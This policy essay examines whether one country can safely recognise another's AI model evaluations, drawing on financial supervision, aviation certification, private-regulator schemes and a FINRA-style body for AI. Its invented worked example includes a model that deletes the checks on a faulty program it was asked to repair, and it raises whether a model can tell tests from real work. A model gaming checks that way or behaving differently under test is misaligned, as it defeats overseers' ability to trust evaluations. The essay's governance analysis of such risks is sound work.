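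The cooperation continued in some form. On 1 December Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tests three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The testers had the models' hacking safeguards switched off, which an outsider normally cannot do without the developer's help. The paper is therefore good evidence of renewed access, but its summary does not mention whether the testers received the models before release.

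### What the home country can withhold

Once a model is on sale, country B's institute can buy access like any other customer, but it cannot buy pre-release access, a version without safeguards, or a model that the developer sells only in its home country. A home government that can influence the developer controls all three.

Suppose country A's officials spend 30 days examining a new model, and the developer then releases it everywhere at once. If country B's institute may not start testing until the day of release and needs three weeks, people in B will have used the model for three weeks before B knows what it can do. If the developer replaces the model eight weeks after release, B's findings will be useful for only five weeks. B also loses its chance to object before release, even though A has only delayed its access.

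Whether the safeguards are on matters more for the accuracy of the result. Suppose the model breaks into 9 of 20 practice networks with its safeguards off but only 1 of 20 with them on, because it usually refuses. A's institute sees both figures, but B's sees only the second. B then knows roughly what an ordinary customer can do today, but not what someone could do after bypassing the refusals or stealing the model. B also can't tell whether A reported the figure of 9 honestly.

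A model like Mythos 5.1 is the hardest case. Even if nobody in B can use it, B may still need a test of how strong it is so that B can prepare its hospitals and banks, because a thief, a careless partner or a foreign intelligence service could turn the model against them. Keeping a dangerous model at home reduces the risk to other countries but does not remove it, and those countries have no evidence of their own about the remaining risk.

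This weakens B's threat to withdraw, which deters A only if B would notice leniency soon enough. B's best way to notice is to test some of A's models itself. If A can block those tests, it can delay detection indefinitely, and the threat no longer deters it. Financial supervisors rarely have this much control over the evidence against them, though the Indian authorities had some because they refused to sign an agreement on information.

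The reversal in October suggests that an important ally can regain access fairly quickly. Britain had something to offer, since its institute is better funded than the American one and its tests also help the developers. Kenya, a member of the same network, would have less to offer. The administration neither published the policy nor announced its end, so no written rule prevents it from making the same request for the next model. When the United States wanted access to Chinese auditors, by contrast, it had an agreement that listed what its inspectors could do.

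### A right to test

A country that wants to test American models could refuse to let developers sell any model there that its own institute has not tested, similar to the threat the United States made over Chinese audits.

The EU has come closest to having legal control over access to models. The AI Act allows the Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to restrict the model on the EU market or recall it if the developer does not deal with a serious risk. If the White House asked OpenAI to refuse access, OpenAI would have to weigh a European fine, and perhaps the loss of the European market, against displeasing its own government. Britain could not have put OpenAI in that position in September because it had no comparable law.

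The EU's power is useful mainly for models on the European market, so it would not have helped with one available only to American organisations. Using it would also harm European companies and public services that had built their work around a model, a difficulty the EU already has with London's clearing houses.

A host country doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The British and American institutes tested DeepSeek V4 Pro without needing the Chinese government's permission. B's institute could run the same model without time limits, remove its safeguards and keep a copy to repeat a disputed test a year later. However, criminals can do the same, and no government can recall the model once people have downloaded it. The strongest models are closed and American, so B can get its best independent evidence about models that are some months behind,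 but it has to ask for access to the most capable ones.

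## Could recognition work for AI without lowering standards?

Country B could rely on country A's AI tests without standards falling if five things were true:

1. B can compare A's results with results from elsewhere.
2. B can check A's results without repeating every test.
3. A and B can agree on a floor, a minimum standard that both must keep.
4. B can withdraw recognition quickly, and A believes that it would.
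5. Refusing recognition protects people in B, so B can afford to refuse.

If all five conditions held, B would notice when A made its tests easier, the floor would define how far was too far, and A would lose something it valued. Financial regulators have sometimes come close to meeting all five with a trusted partner. With AI, B can probably compare and check some kinds of test, and a narrow floor is achievable. Refusal is the weakest point because it protects B from some dangers but hardly at all from others.

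### Comparing results without a common measure of risk

A bank supervisor can use a foreign colleague's figures to estimate losses. If 2% of a bank's loans default in a normal year and the bank recovers half of that money, it loses 1 for every 100 it has lent, and capital of 12 would cover that loss twelve times. Nobody can make a similar estimate of the harm from a model that breaks into 9 of 20 practice networks. That harm depends on how many criminals use the model, whom they attack and how well the victims defend themselves, and there are no decades of records from which to estimate any of this. Hadfield and Clark point out in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that the European and American frameworks for managing AI risk call for developers to assess possible harm, but don't specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable.

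If A and B can never know whether their standards are equivalent, as a sceptic could conclude, B has a good reason not to adopt A's release decisions. But B can still accept A's measurements without a common measure of risk, as long as it knows that A used the agreed tasks, tools, effort and graders. Finance's measure of risk is also partly a convention. The Basel Committee had to limit how far banks' own risk models could lower their capital requirements.

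*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates measurements from decisions for the British institute and the EU AI Office. It sorts their work into four levels of engagement: working jointly, adapting to each other, exchanging information, and staying separate. It lists mutual recognition of evaluation results as something they could do jointly. They would also agree on who evaluates which systems and align how they measure risk, so that each could accept the other's measurements. Each would still set its own risk thresholds to suit domestic priorities.

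The partnership proposed in March 2025 is a sensible idea, but it would have been lopsided at the time, because the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. The AI Office is also a regulator, while the British institute depends on developers' cooperation. A developer might share less with the institute if it expected the AI Office to see the findings, so the two bodies would have to agree on which results the AI Office could use against a company.

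Signing a recognition arrangement does not make results comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, includes an indicator for whether a country's accreditation body has joined an international recognition arrangement such as ILAC's. A country could meet this indicator with a body that accredits toy and food laboratories but has never assessed an AI tester.

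### Checking what A reports

Financial supervisors exchange information partly because each has something the other wants. For example, French banks operate in New York and American banks operate in Paris. The leading AI developers are based in very few countries, so most host countries have little to offer in return for another country's test records.

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that institutes share information in three tiers, depending on whether it could help somebody build more dangerous models or expose a company's secrets:

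- They would share evaluation standards, software for running tests, definitions of AI incidents and lessons about running an institute with the whole international network by default.
- They would decide case by case about detailed test methods, forecasts of what models will be able to do, and the results of pre-release tests once the model is on sale.
- They would normally keep results before release, access to unreleased models and reports of break-ins at AI companies from the network, but might share some of them with a close ally.

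The tiers are based on how much damage a leak would do, which is reasonable for the institute that holds the information. But B most needs A's results before a model is released, and those are in the most restricted tier. Thurnherr wrote for the British and American institutes, the two that had information to share. In September 2026, even the British institute had to wait for access.

B can still learn a lot from records that arrive late. If A shares the full record of last spring's test, B can see how many tokens the testers allowed and what they did when the model got stuck. B can no longer stop that model, but it can decide how far to trust A's next report. For the next model, A could send B a short summary before release under a bilateral agreement. A leak of the summary would be much less dangerous than a leak of the full record. Some duplication is also worth keeping. Thurnherr warns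 that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods and making the same mistakes.

Rivals can share less. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work on AI safety could make models more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets or let a partner plant a backdoor in shared software. Tests for weapons-related abilities are especially sensitive. They think rivals could more safely cooperate on shared protocols and ways to verify what each side is doing with AI. The United States and China might therefore agree on how to run a test long before sharing any results.

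### A floor without a shared aim

In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech argues that financial supervisors agreed after 2008 that they wanted to protect stability, and that digital regulation has no equivalent shared aim. Governments disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and technical work cannot settle these disagreements. Paech would make cooperation binding where interests align, accept differences elsewhere, and attach conditions to market access so that host countries keep some leverage over foreign firms.

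A shared minimum standard for AI could end up vague because governments want different things, or out of date because models change faster than treaties. The Basel Committee's members have taken years to put a single package of bank rules into force, even though they share an aim.

Both problems are smaller if the shared minimum standard covers only a few risks. Governments that disagree about free speech still don't want people to make nerve agents or shut down hospitals. A and B could agree that every model above a certain size must be tested for hacking, weapons and loss of control before release, with a minimum number of tasks and a minimum token limit. A technical committee could revise those minimums every six months without reopening the agreement. B could still require more, which matters because a standard that ten governments can accept may be lower than B's own.

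### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries that meet them. National regulators would oversee the companies. In one version, each country would license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, firms that train models using more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and the development and release of those models. The organisation would assess whether a country had adopted these rules and could enforce them, probably by looking at results, as FATF does. A small country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

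Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export advanced chips and other inputs to them. Aviation offers a precedent. Chinese law recognises foreign certificates of airworthiness and crew licences if the foreign requirements meet the minimum set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The FAA can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country fails to enforce ICAO standards.

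Governments are usually reluctant to punish one another, because the country that acts bears the burden while all the others benefit. Trager and colleagues would therefore make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A country that kept buying from uncertified partners would lose its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid enforcement rather than to carry it out. They admit that this design has a drawback, because the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade of changes that weakened or ended the agreement.

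That danger is greater in AI than in aviation because so few countries have leading developers. American testing is voluntary, so the United States could not meet a standard that required licences. The certified countries would then have to refuse products made with the best American models. This would probably be difficult, since the EU has not managed to cut off even three clearing houses in London. Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of like-minded countries could start. This group could act faster and share more secrets, but countries outside it would have less reason to accept its standards.

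Relying on national regulators would also protect developers' secrets, since foreign inspectors would have no routine access to the leading companies. But the organisation writing the standard needs to know how the best models work. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which persuades governments to share intelligence by letting only a few people see it and punishing leaks. If those safeguards were not enough, the organisation writing the standard could consider one that a leading country recommended without explaining why. Country B would then be asked to trust that rule much as it now has to trust a classified benchmark.

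Their evidence that the approach would work is mixed. They note that aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but aircraft also became safer for reasons unrelated to ICAO. They also cite the rise in compliance with FATF's recommendations, but this measured laws better than results. They cite a more persuasive study by Steven Hoffman and others, in which treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

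### Licensing private regulators

Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments will agree on detailed rules, and their plan doesn't require them to. Each government would choose the results it wanted and license private regulators that could achieve them. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, which could write rules, test models and impose fines. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire a regulator too.

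They illustrate the international version with seven hypothetical private regulators of facial recognition. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the data that companies use to train their systems, regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the finished systems, and regulator 7 asks jury-like panels to judge whether a system treats groups fairly. Canada licenses all seven. Japan distrusts the panels and licenses only 1 to 6, while the United Arab Emirates distrusts data audits and licenses only 4 to 7. A company that hires regulator 1 can sell in Canada and Japan, and one that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries.

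This saves duplicate work and lets each country keep control of its own standard. If the Emirates licensed a careless regulator, that regulator's approval would not give access to the Canadian market, so the Emirates would have less to gain from leniency than a country whose tests others must accept. A poor country could also save money by licensing only regulators that richer countries had already examined. Hadfield and Clark expect governments to recognise one another's tests in some cases, with one country accepting a common standard that a private regulator has tested in another.

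The companies would choose and pay their regulators, as vendors do with security laboratories. Hadfield and Clark argue that regulators would compete by cutting costs without lowering quality, because a government would suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that missed the government's targets. They acknowledge that this depends on the government checking, and mention the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where officials did not check closely enough. They also accept that two or three developers could not sustain a competitive market of regulators. About that many developers now build the most advanced models.

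*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models which payments would make private regulators do good work. In its main example, a good regulator spends 1 unit more than a bad one and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a bad one never does. Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide whether to be careful, and many learn to be careful only when the regulator is good.

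Suppose the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies. Companies under a good regulator act safely, so the regulator catches nobody and ends up with −1, the amount it spent. A bad regulator also catches nobody, but it spends nothing and ends up with 0. Good regulators therefore disappear, and companies become careless again. The bounty fails because it rewards regulators for catching unsafe companies but not for deterring them.

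Now suppose the government pays every regulator 1.2 and takes the money back if the regulator missed an unsafe company. A good regulator keeps the payment and ends up with 0.2, while a bad one loses it and ends up with 0, so regulators earn more by being good. But if companies were careless no matter who regulated them, a good regulator would keep the payment only when it caught both of two competing companies, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). It would lose about 0.57 on average, so the scheme is slow to fix a market where companies are already careless.

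Country B could treat recognition like the payment that works in the model, recognising A's tests by default and stopping if it found that A had missed something A should have caught. But the model assumes that the government finds out about missed cases, which is the hard part for B. It also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies that learn by copying their more successful peers. With only a handful of developers, there would be much less to copy.

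### An American regulator paid for by the industry

In 2026, several people in American government and industry proposed regulating AI companies the way the United States regulates stockbrokers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members' fees, writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms under the supervision of the SEC. In April, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposed a similar body for AI, which every large developer would have to join. Its rules could change nearly as fast as models do, because minor changes could take effect immediately and the supervising agency could suspend them afterwards. Larger changes would need the agency's approval first.

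*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google adopted the structure in June. On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a version that Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy describe as a call for an American-led standards body. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading laboratories would fund the body, that its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, and that it would test powerful models for safety and security. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) adds that it would develop test protocols with government agencies and national laboratories, and that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised the plan. According to ThinkAdvisor's *U.S. Considers Creating FINRA-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop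 a proposal for a body that would report to the SEC, but President Trump had not yet reviewed it. The administration was reportedly still considering the idea in September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026).

Compulsory membership would stop American developers from competing by cutting their own safety tests. Thomas contrasts FINRA, which brokers must join, with stock exchanges, where companies can choose between rulebooks. An earlier proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is closer to the stock exchange model. Governments would authorise several private bodies and protect developers that followed one body's rules from some legal liability. That body could remove the protection from a developer that broke its rules. Thomas also criticises Hadfield and Clark's plan, arguing that a government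 could confirm that private testers had done good work only by running its own tests.

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so it can expel one without much effect on the economy. An AI body might have a dozen, each rich and politically influential. Thomas argues that the public could watch so few companies more closely. That may be true, but the AI body would find it much harder to suspend a member like OpenAI.

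Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, raises a constitutional problem. American courts let private bodies help to regulate only if public officials keep the final authority. A federal appeals court recently concluded that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could block a model's release would need similar supervision, so it would lose some of the speed that makes the idea attractive. Frazier also thinks that a single body would have too much power. He would prefer several specialised ones, each under an existing agency, with CAISI, the government's testing centre, setting minimum standards for all of them. He admits that developers might then look for the most lenient one.

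A body with binding rules would be much better for country B than the voluntary American scheme, because there would be duties, test reports and penalties for B to assess. But the rules would bind only companies under American law, so the body could end a race between companies without preventing one between countries. Developers would fund the body, and its American supervisors would have no duty to protect people in B. B should therefore treat it like any other foreign tester.

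### Withdrawing recognition in time

AI could leave country B even more dependent on country A than the EU is on London's clearing houses. If only four or five companies make the best models and nearly all of them are in A, B has nowhere else to get such models.

However, the speed of change helps B. If B refuses only the next model, it disrupts nobody on the first day. The developer begins to lose sales as customers elsewhere move to the new model, and B's own companies fall behind at the same rate. B can therefore credibly threaten to refuse the model for a few months, which may be long enough for A to repeat a bad test, but a threat to refuse it for a year is less credible.

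If B refuses A's closed models, its hospitals and companies can use open-weight models instead, although B cannot recall those. The open-weight models may be some months behind, and B would have to test them without much help from the developer. Even so, B's threat to refuse is stronger than it would be if the only alternative were no AI at all.

### What refusal protects

If Britain had refused to let Landsbanki open branches in London, British savers would have lost nothing through those branches when the bank failed. A financial crisis can still spread across borders through markets, but a country that turns away a foreign bank keeps out much of the risk.

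How well B can protect itself by refusing an AI model depends on the type of danger. If an AI assistant sometimes deletes customers' files or gives harmful medical advice, most of the harm falls on its users, and B can prevent that harm by keeping the assistant off its market. If the same model can break into hospital networks, refusing it stops an attacker who can only get it through B's market, but not one in country C. Refusal therefore gives B less protection against dangerous capabilities, which most institutes test for, than against poor behaviour.

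If refusing a model would not keep its dangers out of country B, then B has little to threaten country A with, which one could take as an argument against recognition. It is also an argument against insisting on a second test, because B gains less by repeating A's test than by learning the result early enough to prepare. For such dangers, B should care most about an agreed minimum standard and a quick exchange of warnings.

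Trager and colleagues' trade restrictions would put more pressure on A than refusing a single model, because they also cover other products made with A's AI. Withholding chips is the only measure in these proposals that would directly slow the development of dangerous models abroad, but it would do little against a country that designs its own chips or has already bought enough.

### A stepwise arrangement for countries A and B

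The following arrangement combines mechanisms from finance and product testing with parts of the proposals above. No government has adopted it. It assumes that A and B have agreed on a narrow floor and that A reports the result of every task. As before, the figures are invented.

B accepts A's test results but keeps the release decision. In those tests, A's model broke into 9 of 20 practice networks, deleted the checks on 1 of the 50 faulty programs it was asked to repair, and gave usable answers to 3 of 200 disguised requests for help with weapons. B treats the break-in figure as a minimum and asks for evidence that the model could not tell the repair test from real work. It also runs the 200 disguised requests in its own language, and 14 get a usable answer. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. B tells the developer to improve the safeguards in that language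 before release, and limits the hacking tools to vetted customers until B's hospitals have updated their systems. None of this means A did anything wrong, and accepting A's results saves B from repeating three weeks of work.

Next, B repeats a sample of A's tests, concentrating on those the model failed, because weak elicitation may have caused the failures. B might pick four of the 11 networks the model did not enter and allow it ten times as many tokens. If the model now entered three of them, B would have good reason to think A had stopped too early.

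Suppose country A clears ten models a year, country B repeats part of the test for two of them, and each repeat has a 60% chance of exposing a lenient test. If A is lenient with all ten, B has an 84% chance of noticing within a year (1 − 0.4²). If A is lenient with only two, perhaps those of a favoured company, and B chooses at random, the chance falls to 23%, and B would need three years for a better-than-even chance. B should therefore choose one model because it is dangerous and pick the other at random, so that A cannot predict both. If A or the developer blocks a repeat, B should count that repeat as a failure. The American law on Chinese auditors worked similarly.

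B also gives each result an expiry date, say six months after the test, or sooner if the developer changes the model or gives it powerful new tools. If half of the ten models are still on sale after six months, A has to run five more tests. More frequent tests would catch more changes but would use up most of the time that recognition was meant to save.

If a repeat reveals a serious fault, B restricts recognition in stages. It publishes its doubts at once and raises the number of repeats from two to five. After 30 days without a convincing answer, it stops accepting A's results on the subject in doubt, such as hacking, and tests that subject itself. After 60 days, it refuses any new model from A that it has not fully tested, but models already in use stay available. B can skip these stages in an emergency, and it keeps exchanging warnings with A throughout.

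Finally, B writes down in advance how A can regain recognition. A might have to explain the fault, correct its method and repeat the doubtful tests while B's staff watch. If B confirms the next three results it checks, recognition returns automatically. The conditions must not involve tariffs or foreign policy, so A's institute can always meet them without help from other ministries.

| Step | Failure it addresses | What it costs |
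|---|---|---|
| Accept results, keep the release decision | A decides what risk B's public must bear | Officials who can read test reports; some delay for developers |
| Repeat a sample | B cannot tell a harmless model from a weak test | A small testing team and access to the model |
| Set an expiry date | B relies on a result that no longer describes the model | More tests for A |
| Restrict in stages | A threat so drastic that nobody believes it | Up to 60 days of reliance on doubtful tests, unless B uses its emergency power |
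| Offer a route back | A has no reason to correct the fault | B gives up a bargaining tool |

The arrangement still saves work. Ten full tests of three weeks each would occupy a team in B for 30 weeks a year. Under the arrangement, the team spends six weeks reading ten reports at three working days each, perhaps two weeks on two partial repeats, and four weeks on ten short language tests, or 12 weeks in all.

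Even that is too much for a country with three officials, but host countries could divide the repeats among themselves. Five hosts that each checked two different models would cover all ten. They would have to trust one another's results, which should be easier than trusting A's, because none of them has a developer of its own to protect. A and its developers would have to let in five teams instead of one, and may well refuse unless the five countries together form a market they don't want to lose.
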